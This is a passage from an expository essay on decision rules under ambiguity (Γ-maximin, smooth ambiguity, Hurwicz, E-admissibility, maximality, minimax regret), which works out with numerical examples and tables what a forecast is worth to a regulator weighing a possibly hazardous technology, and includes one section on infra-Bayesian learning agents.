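Iskandar concedes that the rule can be conservative when the credal set is broad or contains extreme distributions. It can also be conservative when the set is narrow. If the agency knew that p was between 0 and 0.11, proceeding would have an expected payoff between −1 and 10, and the agency would still restrict.

The result also depends on the top of the agency's range, though not on the bottom. If the range ends at p, the forecast is worth 9 − 27p, which is 2.25 at p = 0.25, 0.9 at 0.30, 0.09 at 0.33 and zero once p reaches one third. This is awkward because the top of the range is the most pessimistic estimate, which often has the least evidence behind it.

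One reply is that the set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem comes from a person's preferences, and need not contain every distribution that the evidence allows. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, build this into the model by separating the set that the evidence supports from the set on which the person acts. In the most specific version, the person shrinks the first set towards its centre. An act is then worth

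ε × (its lowest expected payoff over the full set) + (1 − ε) × (its expected payoff at the centre),

where ε, between 0 and 1, is the person's degree of imprecision aversion. Ellsberg had already suggested a formula of this kind. At ε = 1 it is Γ-maximin applied to all the evidence allows, and at ε = 0 it is expected utility with a single prior. The centre of the agency's range is 0.16.

| ε | Range the agency acts on | Value of perfect information | Value of the forecast |
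|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 only | 8.4 | 4.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 to 0.23 | 7.7 | 2.79 |
| 1 | 0.02 to 0.30 | 7 | 0.9 |

More caution makes information less valuable here, but more valuable in Iskandar's two-state example, where the value of perfect information is 1 + ε. The agency has a safe option, and a more cautious agency expects to use it more often whatever it learns. In the two-state example, both actions are risky and only information can remove the risk. So even if the rule is overcautious, that alone does not show whether it leads people to spend too little or too much on research.

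Shrinking the set only partly reduces the sensitivity to its edge. If the agency moved the top of its range from 0.30 to 0.25, the value of the forecast would rise by 1.35 at ε = 1 and by about 1.01 at ε = 0.5. The agency would also have to justify its choice of ε. Gärdenfors and Sahlin would accept that someone has to decide where the set ends, since they think this decision expresses an attitude to risk. Some sensitivity to the edge is also appropriate for a regulator who wants a conclusion that everyone with a defensible prior can accept, because admitting a more pessimistic prior adds another critic to satisfy. It is less appropriate for an agency that only wants to do well on average.

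### Learning agents that plan for the worst model

Experiments with artificial agents give some idea of what an agent loses by being this cautious. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework from AI safety research, is meant for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to include the true state of the world. The agent uses a set of models instead of a single prior and picks the policy with the best worst-case expected value. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent records how well its policy would have done in them, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

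In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this type for simple repeated choices. With a single model in its set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave a second box behind. The agent made the best choice at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but that accuracy and all the payoffs were known, so the test involved no ambiguity.

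Another test had two slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out could change at every pull. The agent knew only that the chance was always between 30% and 70% for the first arm and between 40% and 80% for the second. It always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the first. It would have continued even if the first arm had paid better for a long time, since an adversary might have arranged this to mislead it. Past payouts therefore had no value to it as information.

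The Bayesian agents in this comparison did worse in their worst case, but each began certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The test is stronger evidence that a badly chosen prior can lead to poor results than that the worst-case rule is better.

In the most informative test, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to learn which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm was also a trap, with a small chance of paying −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky, though it used ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more. Regret here means the total expected shortfall from the best policy for the true world.

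| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior, and far better than one that thought risk very unlikely. With that wrong prior, a Bayesian agent that explored more, by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs, did almost as badly. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent used what it learned to identify the arm with the higher average reward and then avoid it. Its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so a regret of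 39.6 means that the agent chose that arm 99 times.

The Bayesian agent's prior had to be very wrong to do so much damage. The reported regrets fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. Under those conditions, a Bayesian agent that knew which arm paid more would have avoided the trapped arm if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. Aryal and colleagues tested no Bayesian agent with a prior between 1% and 99%, so their results don't show how the worst-case rule compares with a Bayesian agent whose prior is moderately cautious.

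## Weighting the rival probabilities instead of taking the worst

Under Γ-maximin, the most pessimistic prior determines what proceeding is worth, even if hardly any evidence supports that prior. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed a rule, known as the smooth ambiguity model, that uses every prior and gives the less plausible ones less influence.

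### How the smooth ambiguity model works

The decision-maker lists the distributions P₁, …, Pₙ that might be correct and gives each one a weight μᵢ, with the weights adding to one. These weights are second-order probabilities, meaning probabilities that a given probability distribution is the right one. An act f then has the value

V(f) = Σᵢ μᵢ φ(E_Pᵢ[u(f)]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility with the weighted average of the priors, and the person is ambiguity-neutral. If φ is concave, a fall in expected payoff lowers φ by more than an equal rise would raise it. An option then loses value when its expected payoff varies from one prior to another, and the person is ambiguity-averse.

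This allows the usual preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's two-urn problem. Suppose someone thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to be three-quarters red or three-quarters black. Their overall chance of winning is 1/2 with either urn. But with the unknown urn, the chance is 3/4 under one distribution and 1/4 under the other, so a person with a concave φ prefers the known urn.

Suppose the agency has φ(x) = −exp(−0.1x) and thinks p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.12. Proceeding has an expected payoff of 8 in the first case and −2 in the second, an average of 3. The corresponding values of φ are −0.449 and −1.221, which average −0.835. This equals φ(1.80), so the agency considers proceeding as good as a sure payoff of 1.80, its certainty equivalent. Ambiguity reduces the value of proceeding by 1.20, but the agency still prefers it to restricting.

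Replacing the 0.1 in φ with a larger coefficient makes the agency more averse to ambiguity. As the coefficient goes to infinity, the rule converges to Γ-maximin, as *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) notes. In that limit the weights no longer matter, provided none is zero. If the rival values are 0.02 and 0.30, an ambiguity-neutral agency proceeds if the weight on 0.30 is below about 29%. An agency with a coefficient of 0.1 proceeds only if that weight is below about 8%, and an agency using Γ-maximin restricts at any positive weight.

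Klibanoff and colleagues stress that their model separates ambiguity, a feature of a person's beliefs, from the person's attitude to it. An analyst can therefore keep the agency's weights fixed and ask how much more it would pay for information if it were more averse to ambiguity.

### Learning the odds and learning the outcome

Information can resolve ambiguity by revealing p, or resolve risk by revealing whether the technology is hazardous. Counting the balls in Ellsberg's urn does the first, and seeing which ball is drawn does the second. An agency that learns that p is 0.02 still faces a 2% chance of a hazard, while one that learns whether the technology is hazardous no longer needs to know p.

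Suppose again that p is 0.02 or 0.12. An agency that learns p before deciding will proceed if it is 0.02, for an expected payoff of 8, and restrict if it is 0.12, for a payoff of 0. For an ambiguity-neutral agency, the prospect of deciding with this information is worth 4 and proceeding without it is worth 3, so learning p is worth 1.0. For an ambiguity-averse agency, deciding with the information is worth 3.22 and proceeding without it is worth 1.80, so aversion raises the value of learning p to 1.4.

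Now suppose that p is 0.02 or 0.30. Without information the agency restricts, whether or not it is averse, because proceeding would have an expected payoff of 8 or −20. If it learns p, its expected payoff is again 8 or 0. The information is worth 4.0 to the neutral agency but only 3.2 to the averse one, so aversion makes it less valuable here.

The difference comes from what the agency would do without the information. In both examples, learning p leads to the same prospect, and aversion lowers its value by 0.78 because the agency does not yet know which value of p it will find. In the first example, the agency would otherwise proceed with p unknown, and aversion lowers the value of doing so by 1.20. In the second, it would otherwise restrict, which involves no ambiguity, so aversion does not change the value of that option.

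The forecast and perfect information follow the same pattern. The values below assume the agency plans ahead, so φ applies to the expected payoff of a whole plan at each value of p.

| Possible values of p | Agency | Learning p | The forecast | Learning the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.12 | Neutral | 1.00 | 4.11 | 6.30 |
| 0.02 or 0.12 | Averse | 1.42 | 5.22 | 7.49 |
| 0.02 or 0.30 | Neutral | 4.00 | 4.68 | 8.40 |
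| 0.02 or 0.30 | Averse | 3.22 | 3.98 | 8.30 |

Even in the first example, aversion raises the value of learning p only until the coefficient in φ reaches about 0.33, where the value peaks at about 1.9. An agency more averse than that restricts without information in both examples, and the value of learning p falls towards zero, its value under Γ-maximin, as aversion increases.

Doctors face a similar choice between treating a patient, testing first and doing nothing. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* (2022) applies the smooth model to this choice. If the treatment's failure rate is ambiguous, treating is like proceeding and doing nothing is like restricting. Ambiguity aversion then makes testing more attractive to a doctor who would otherwise treat, and less attractive to one who would otherwise do nothing. If the probability of illness is ambiguous instead,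 the effects reverse, because doing nothing is now the option whose prospects vary most. Felder and Sevim (2024), in *Value and demand for genetic information and ambiguity aversion revisited*, likewise find that aversion raises the value of a genetic test for people who think they are unlikely to carry the mutation.

### Snow's result

Snow (2010), in *Ambiguity and the value of information*, proved that the value of resolving ambiguity rises both with the amount of ambiguity and with aversion to it. Kops and Pasichnichenko, in *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, also found a correlation between aversion and the value of information in an experiment. The fall from 4.0 to 3.2 seems to contradict Snow's theorem, but it lies outside the theorem's conditions:

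- The person follows a version of the smooth model.
- Greater ambiguity means that the rival probabilities move further apart while their weighted average stays the same.
- The information reduces ambiguity but leaves the person's expectations unchanged, as Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, points out.
- The person chooses an act before the ambiguity is resolved. Hoy, Peter and Richter (2014), in *Take-up for genetic tests and ambiguity*, note that the information therefore cannot improve the choice.

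Information of this kind would replace the agency's rival values of 0.02 and 0.12 with a known probability of 0.07. An ordinary study could not do that, since it would find either 0.02 or 0.12. Getting this information is more like exchanging Ellsberg's unknown urn for the known one. The averse agency would pay 1.20 for the exchange, the difference between 3 and 1.80. If the rival values were 0 and 0.14, which have the same average, it would pay 2.27. If they were 0.02 and 0.30, it would pay nothing, because it would restrict either way. Snow's theorem implies that greater aversion can't lower any of these amounts.

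The value of learning p therefore comes partly from removing the ambiguity and partly from being able to respond to the finding. In the first example, removing the ambiguity contributes 1.20 of the 1.42, and being able to respond contributes the other 0.22. In the second, the whole 3.22 comes from being able to respond. Snow's theorem covers only the value of removing ambiguity. Aversion reduces the value of being able to respond, because the agency doesn't know in advance whether the finding will be good or bad.

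Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *The Price for Information about Probabilities and its Relation with Capacities*, separate the same two parts with a bet on an urn. In their related model, a person's decision weights for an event and its opposite can add up to less than one. If the bet is compulsory, an expected-utility maximizer would pay nothing to learn the odds, so any price a person would pay reflects ambiguity aversion. If the bet pays $100 or nothing and the person is indifferent to risk, a price of $10 implies that the weights for the two colours add up to 0.8. If the person may withdraw after learning the odds, the price also includes the value of that option.

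Hoy and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Snow by applying φ in a different place. In their model, only a person who takes a genetic test faces an ambiguity penalty, for not knowing what the result will be. A person who declines the test judges their prospects by the average probability. On this approach, learning p is worth only 0.22 to the averse agency in the first example, compared with 1.0 to a neutral one. The approach also makes information harmful when it can't change the choice. If p were 0.02 or 0.08, the agency would proceed either way, and learning p would be worth −0.44. It would be worth 0 if φ applied in the same way with and without the information.

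Hoy and colleagues offer this as a reason few people take genetic tests. When clinics offered free, anonymous tests for Huntington's disease, 9% to 20% of people at risk asked for one. But people who decline a test remain just as unsure of their risk, so the model seems to describe a dread of bad news more than a dislike of unknown odds. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* adds that this use of φ does not fully fit the framework of Klibanoff and colleagues and requires extending it.

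### The Hurwicz rule

A simpler way to soften Γ-maximin is to consider the best case as well as the worst. The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives an act the value

h × (its lowest expected payoff) + (1 − h) × (its highest expected payoff),

where h, between 0 and 1, measures pessimism. At h = 1 the rule is Γ-maximin, and at h = 0 only the best case counts. With p anywhere from 0.02 to 0.30, proceeding is worth 8 − 28h, so the agency proceeds only if h is below 2/7.

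Each of the agency's plans that depends on p does best at p = 0.02 and worst at p = 0.30, so the rule is equivalent to using the single value p = 0.02 + 0.28h. At h = 0.75 this is 0.23, which is also the value Γ-maximin uses if the agency first shrinks its range halfway towards the centre, as in the model of Gajdos and colleagues. With only two states, the two methods always rank options the same way when h is at least one half. An observer therefore can't tell from the agency's choices whether it has a wide range and moderate pessimism or a narrow range and complete pessimism. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes indeterminacy as a known problem with rules of this type.

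In *The impact of information that reduces ambiguity on the use of pesticides*, Couture, Lemarié and colleagues (2018) use the Hurwicz rule to value warnings of crop disease. They compare a warning that tells the farmer whether the probability lies in the upper or lower half of its range with information that halves the range around the same midpoint. The warning is worth at least as much, because the farmer can choose differently depending on which half it reports. The two are worth the same if the farmer would make the same choice either way.

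### Do the weights bring back the missing prior?

The Hurwicz rule needs no weights on the priors, but it ignores everything between the two extremes. The smooth model needs weights, but if the agency can put equal weights on 0.02 and 0.30, it already has a single prior, p = 0.16. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) uses this reduction to define ambiguity neutrality. People who favour a best guess will ask why the agency doesn't simply act on 0.16, and people who think the evidence supports no single prior will object that it doesn't support equal weights either.

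One answer is that the weights only have to express the decision-maker's own beliefs, and that a concave φ is a reasonable precaution for someone with little confidence in those beliefs. The weights are easiest to interpret when data could eventually settle which distribution is right. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives axioms for the smooth model in that case. Data could settle the failure rate of a widely used drug, for example, but the success or failure of a one-off technology would not reveal whether p had been 0.02 or 0.30.

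The economist Larry Epstein criticized the model's foundations in 2010 with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, argues that the model handles those cases naturally and that they pose no problem for separating ambiguity from attitudes to it. In practice, though, observers may struggle to separate the two. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) points out that if φ is a straight line, a person's choices depend only on the average of the rival distributions, so different weights with the same average produce the same choices. The paper leaves open when an observer could distinguish a change in someone's weights from a change in attitude.

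The objection is strongest when people disagree about the weights. With rival values of 0.02 and 0.30, moving the weight on 0.30 from three quarters to one quarter raises the value of learning p from 1.5 to 5.3 for the averse agency. At equal weights, the value for an averse agency differs from that for a neutral one by only 0.8. Critics who cannot agree on p are therefore unlikely to agree on what the information is worth, even if they accept the same φ. The smooth model is more useful to an agency that has reasonable weights but little confidence in them.

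Economists and others also disagree about whether a public agency should be ambiguity-averse at all. *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* cites the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who argues that regulators should not let anxiety about uncertainty affect their decisions, and others who think caution is right when beliefs are somewhat arbitrary. An agency that agreed with Fleurbaey would use a straight line for φ, which amounts to averaging its priors into a single best guess and acting on it.

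## Information as a way to rule options out

Γ-maximin, the smooth model and the Hurwicz rule all give each option a score, so they always rank proceeding against restricting. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley thought a set of priors often supports no ranking. If some priors favour proceeding and others favour restricting, both options are permissible and the agency has no grounds yet for preferring either.

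Bradley and Steele defend a rule of this kind because it "does not contrive a preference between incommensurable options where there is none". They picture the credal set as a committee whose members each hold one prior. When the members disagree about which of two options is better, the committee has no preference. Information is useful on this view because it can lead the members to agree.

### Three tests for a permissible option

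Levi's test, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Walley's test, maximality, rules out an option only if a single alternative beats it under every prior. A third test, interval dominance, rules out an option if its highest expected payoff over the set is below the lowest expected payoff of some alternative.

Interval dominance is the weakest test because it compares one option's best case with another's worst case, even if no single prior produces both. The agency's expected payoff is between −20 and 8 if it always proceeds, and between 0.9 and 8.46 if it follows the forecast. These intervals overlap, so interval dominance permits both plans. But following the forecast is better by at least 0.46 at every value of p, so the other two tests rule out always proceeding.

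*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares the tests using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 28% to 70%.

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
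| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | Rules out | Rules out | Rules out |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Permits | Permits | Rules out |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | Permits | Rules out | Rules out |

Bet 4 fails every test because even its best case is worse than the sure 2.35 from bet 5. Bet 6 fails maximality because bet 1 is slightly better at every probability in the range. Bet 5 passes maximality because no single bet is better than it throughout the range. It fails E-admissibility because, at each probability in the range, either bet 2 or bet 3 is better.

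Troffaes proves that, as in this example, every E-admissible option is always maximal and every maximal option survives interval dominance. With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality agree. The Γ-maximin choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. In the example, that choice is bet 5.

### A sure payment that no prior favours

A simpler example comes from *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, the opposite bet pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 for certain. The event's probability x lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so each bet's expected payoff does too.

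Γ-maximin selects the sure 0.4, because each bet could be worth as little as 0.25. Maximality permits all three options, since the first bet is better than 0.4 only if x is above 0.4, and the opposite bet only if x is below 0.6. E-admissibility permits the two bets and rules out the sure payment, because one of the bets is worth at least 0.5 whatever x is.

For Levi, Γ-maximin can pick an option that no member of the committee thinks best. Someone who wants a guarantee won't mind, because neither bet guarantees as much as that option. Troffaes accepts Γ-maximin for people who care only about the most pessimistic case.

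Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets is worth 0.5 under every prior, so everyone on the committee would prefer it to the sure payment. Troffaes makes the same argument against bet 5. Choosing bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% is worth 2.40 whatever the chance of heads. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility select the same options if all such mixtures are available and the credal set includes its boundary. The argument is weaker for a regulator who can't choose at random.

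In *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) propose a rule between the two, in which the decision-maker limits how far apart the priors used to defend an option can be. The sure 0.4 is at least as good as the first bet only if x is at most 0.4, and at least as good as the opposite bet only if x is at least 0.6. Defending it against both bets therefore takes two priors at least 20 percentage points apart. If the sure payment were 0.49, priors two points apart would be enough.

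Whether to keep such an option can also depend on what the decision-maker expects to learn. *Eliminating Design Alternatives Based on Imprecise Information* (Rekuc, Aughenbaugh and colleagues, 2006) compares a car design that performs moderately well at every temperature with one that is better in the cold and another that is better in the heat. E-admissibility rules out the all-round design. This does no harm if the engineers will know the operating temperature before they commit, because one of the specialized designs will then be best. But engineers usually stop collecting information before they have resolved all the uncertainty, and most cars have to run at many temperatures. Rekuc and colleagues therefore recommend maximality for most design work.

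### How information settles a choice

A decision-maker with several permissible options can gather more information or choose among them arbitrarily. Rekuc and colleagues, following Walley, regard any such choice as rationally defensible. Schervish and colleagues prove, however, that merely permissible bets can add up to a sure loss, although bets that the decision rules strictly favour over not betting cannot. In their example, the rules allow someone to pay 0.6 for each of two bets, since either could be worth 0.75, and lose 0.2 whatever happens.

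Proceeding and restricting are both permissible for the agency at first, under all three tests. The forecast settles the choice whichever result it gives.

| | Range of p | Width | Expected payoff of proceeding | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | 0.02 to 0.30 | 0.28 | −20 to 8 | Both |
| After no alarm | 0.005 to 0.087 | 0.08 | 1.3 to 9.5 | Proceed |
| After an alarm | 0.14 to 0.77 | 0.63 | −67 to −4 | Restrict |

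An alarm more than doubles the width of the range. The agency is then less sure how probable a hazard is, but it knows what to do because the whole range lies above the 0.10 cut-off. The width of a probability range is therefore a poor measure of what someone has learned. In a related point about choosing among three sites, *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) notes that some factors can change a probability substantially without changing which site is best, while others with a smaller effect may be more likely to change the choice.

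Width is nevertheless a common measure. *A Comparison of Information Management using Imprecise Probabilities and Precise Bayesian Updating* (Aughenbaugh and Herrmann, 2008) uses it, among other measures, to study which of three components an engineer should test. Aughenbaugh and Herrmann would ideally measure information by its effect on the value of the final product, but engineers often have no model of that value early in a project.

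Width also behaves more predictably in their setting, which involves repeated tests of the same component. Each prior for the failure rate has a mean t and a weight s, which can be read as a number of imaginary past tests. After m failures in n real tests, the mean becomes

(st + m) / (s + n).

If every prior has the same weight s, n tests shrink the range of means by the factor s/(s + n), whatever their results. Suppose p is a failure rate with prior means from 0.02 to 0.30, each with a weight of 10, and the cut-off is still 0.10. Ten tests would halve the range but would not always settle the choice.

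| Failures in ten tests | Range of means | Width | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.14 | Both |
| 1 | 0.06 to 0.20 | 0.14 | Both |
| 2 | 0.11 to 0.25 | 0.14 | Restrict |

No result of ten tests could settle the choice in favour of proceeding. That would take more than 20 tests without a failure.

Troffaes points out that under all three tests, removing priors from a credal set never makes more options permissible. Learning that p is at most 0.08, for example, would leave proceeding as the only permissible option. But an alarm changes the probability under every prior instead of removing some priors, so it can also make more options permissible. Suppose a cruder forecast raises an alarm in 60% of hazardous cases and 20% of harmless ones. If p lies between 0.02 and 0.08, the agency should proceed. After an alarm, the range is 0.058 to 0.21, and restricting becomes permissible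 too.

### Measuring what the information achieved

One candidate measure is the chance that the information will settle the choice. For the original forecast, this is 100% under every prior. Perfect information also scores 100%, although it is worth more than the forecast at every p in the range, because the measure ignores how much the agency gains from a settled choice. The chance may also depend on the prior. For example, a test that raises an alarm in 50% of hazardous cases and 5% of harmless ones settles the choice only when it raises an alarm. The probability of an alarm is about 6% at p = 0.02 and 19% at p = 0.30.

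Counting the eliminated options is more useful when there are many options to choose from. Rekuc and colleagues apply maximality to the design of a gearbox for an off-road racing vehicle, with ten uncertain quantities, including the vehicle's mass and the roughness of the course. They start with gear ratios from 0.5 to 5.0 and can immediately discard those outside 1.05 to 2.55. They then use the narrower range to eliminate sizes for the input gear, and go on to narrow the other dimensions. Each elimination saves the cost of developing designs that could not have been best.

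But the number of remaining options doesn't show how much they differ. If the probability of heads in Troffaes's example lay between 39% and 41%, bets 2 and 3 would both be permissible, although their expected payoffs would never differ by more than 0.05. A range from 41% to 66% would be much wider but would leave only bet 3 permissible.

Counting eliminated options also misses partial progress. From the agency's full range, the cruder forecast leads to probabilities of 0.058 to 0.56 after an alarm and 0.010 to 0.18 after silence. Both options remain permissible in either case, so the forecast eliminates neither. Yet an agency with a single prior of p = 0.10 would pay up to 3.6 for it.

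Jansen and colleagues measure partial progress towards ruling an option out. They define the extent of an option as the greatest distance between two priors in the set that both make it best. Proceeding is best for p from 0.02 to 0.10, an extent of 0.08, and restricting is best from 0.10 to 0.30, an extent of 0.20. After silence from the cruder forecast, the extents are about 0.09 for proceeding and 0.08 for restricting, so proceeding now has the slightly larger extent. Extent doesn't measure how plausible the priors are. Treating a longer stretch of priors as more probable would require spreading weight evenly over the range, and the agency may have no grounds for doing so.

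Another approach is to report an interval of values. *Applying Information Economics and Imprecise Probabilities to Data Collection in Design* uses imprecise probabilities to bound the value to engineers of collecting more data. The agency gets such an interval if it treats buying the forecast as one more option and commits to a plan in advance. Under E-admissibility, the agency must buy if the price is below 0.46, may buy or decline between 0.46 and 6.3, and must decline above 6.3.

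These limits are the ends of the fixed-measure envelope. Buying is best under some prior if the price is no higher than the highest EVSI, and declining is best under some prior if the price is no lower than the lowest EVSI. The envelope therefore tells someone who follows E-admissibility when they have to buy and when they have to decline. It leaves out what to do in between, and the rule is equally silent there. (If the agency instead decides afresh after each signal, these rules can in some problems even permit it to pay to avoid evidence.)

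Maximality allows the agency to pay even more, up to 8.46. At a price of 7, proceeding without the forecast is better than buying it if p is below about 0.11, and restricting without it is better than buying if p is above about 0.074. At least one of these alternatives is therefore better than buying at each p, but neither is better across the whole range. Buying at this price is therefore permissible under maximality even though no prior makes it the best option, as with the sure 0.4.

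E-admissibility and maximality return sets of plans without scoring them, so they provide no scores to subtract when calculating a rule-specific value of information. Iskandar therefore holds that these rules need a further convention, but does not specify which one.

Levi's own theory applies E-admissibility first and then secondary considerations such as security. Suppose a person measures security by the lowest expected payoff and can choose either of the two opposite bets or the sure 0.4. Without information, they take one of the bets, even though its lowest expected payoff is only 0.25, because E-admissibility has already ruled out the sure payment. Learning whether the event will happen guarantees them 1, so the information is worth 0.75 to them. It is worth 0.6 to someone who uses Γ-maximin from the start, and at most 0.5 to anyone with a single prior in the range.

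Under the same convention, the forecast is worth 0.9 to the agency, as it is under Γ-maximin. Both options are E-admissible without the forecast, so the agency chooses between them by security and restricts.

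## Minimizing regret when no prior is credible

Under Γ-maximin, a low payoff counts against an option even in a state where no other option would have done better. Minimax regret counts only the losses that a better choice would have avoided. An option's regret in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

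minₐ maxₛ [ max_d u(d, s) − u(a, s) ].

Despite the name, regret isn't an emotion here. It is the shortfall Dₐ used earlier to calculate EVPI.

Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in response to the statistician Abraham Wald's work on maximin. He called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that following it can mean acting as if one knew nothing, however much relevant evidence one collects. The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, gives clinical trials as an example. When a trial assigns equal numbers of patients to two treatments, following minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better, while the maximin choice does not depend on the results.

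Manski also favors minimax regret because the largest regret measures how much a decision-maker could lose by not knowing the true state. An option with a small largest regret has a payoff close to the best available in every state. Minimax regret and maximin agree when the best available payoff is the same in every state, as in Iskandar's example of two actions with payoffs of +1 or −1. They can differ when some states are bad no matter what the decision-maker does.

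### The forecast's value in terms of regret

When the evidence limits the probabilities to a credal set, the agency can calculate each plan's expected regret under every probability in the set and find the highest value. For the two plans that ignore the forecast, expected regret is the expected shortfall found earlier, which is 90p for always proceeding and 10(1 − p) for always restricting.

For plans that use the forecast, regret is the chance of a mistake times the resulting loss. A plan that follows the forecast mistakenly restricts 10% of harmless technologies, for a regret of 0.1 × 10 = 1. It mistakenly allows 20% of hazardous ones, for a regret of 0.2 × 90 = 18. The expected regret is (1 − p) + 18p, or 1 + 17p.

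| Plan | Expected regret | Largest for p from 0.02 to 0.30 | Largest for p from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 90p | 27 | 90 |
| Always restrict | 10 − 10p | 9.8 | 10 |
| Proceed only if there is no alarm | 1 + 17p | 6.1 | 18 |
| Proceed only if there is an alarm | 9 + 63p | 27.9 | 72 |

Under this rule, the value of information is the fall in the largest expected regret:

min over acts of max E_P[regret] − min over plans of max E_P[regret].

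Without the forecast, the agency restricts and its largest regret is 9.8. With the forecast, its largest regret is 6.1, so the forecast is worth 3.7. Perfect information removes all regret and is worth 9.8.

An agency that minimizes regret would therefore pay 3 for the forecast, while one using Γ-maximin, which depends only on p = 0.30, would pay at most 0.9. Minimax regret also depends on p = 0.02, where restricting the technology would almost certainly waste a harmless one. But the 3.7 is the difference between a worst case at p = 0.02 and a worst case at p = 0.30, so it is not the gain that someone with a particular prior would expect.

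The benchmark for regret has to stay the same with and without the information. Iskandar describes regret differently, as the loss relative to the best strategy under each distribution. If that strategy may use the forecast whenever the agency has it, the benchmark improves when the agency gets the forecast. Following the forecast is the best strategy at every p in the range, so its regret would be zero, and the forecast would be worth as much as perfect information (8 in both cases).

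A moving benchmark can also make free information look harmful. If p lay between 0.30 and 0.40, restricting would be the best choice throughout that range without the forecast, so its regret would be zero. With the forecast, no plan would be best throughout the range, and the smallest achievable regret would be 0.9. The forecast would be worth −0.9, even though the agency could ignore it. If regret were measured against hindsight instead, the forecast would be worth zero.

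### When any probability is possible

Suppose now that the evidence allows p to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The largest possible regret is 10 from restricting and 18 from following the forecast, so an agency that must choose a definite plan would ignore the forecast and restrict. If it may randomize, it can lower its largest regret further.

Without the forecast, the agency proceeds with some probability q. Its regret is 10(1 − q) if the technology is harmless and 90q if it is hazardous. Raising q lowers the first and raises the second, so the maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 0.10, where both are 9.

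Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, gives the general formula for two options. If M₁ is the most that the first option can beat the second by, and M₂ is the most that the second can beat the first by, the smallest achievable largest regret is

M₁M₂ / (M₁ + M₂).

For the agency, this is (10 × 90) / 100 = 9.

With the forecast, the agency restricts after an alarm and proceeds with probability r after silence. A harmless technology then goes ahead with probability 0.9r, for a regret of 10 − 9r. A hazardous one goes ahead with probability 0.2r, for a regret of 18r. The two regrets are equal, at about 6.7, when r = 10/27 (about 0.37). The forecast lowers the largest regret from 9 to 6.7, so it is worth about 2.3, whereas under maximin it is worth nothing.

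Randomizing also changes the values for the original range of 0.02 to 0.30. The largest regret falls from 9.8 to 9 without the forecast and stays at 6.1 with it, so the forecast is worth 2.9 instead of 3.7. Perfect information is worth 9, which is also the top of the fixed-measure envelope for EVPI. By the minimax theorem, these two values are always equal when the decision-maker can randomize freely.

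A regulator that can't choose at random can sometimes get the same effect by dividing a population. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends this for medical treatments whose relative merits are unknown. Giving each treatment to some of the patients guarantees some mistakes but limits their size. The agency could similarly allow the technology at a tenth of sites, provided its harm is proportional to its use. This would not work for a hazard that could spread everywhere from a single site.

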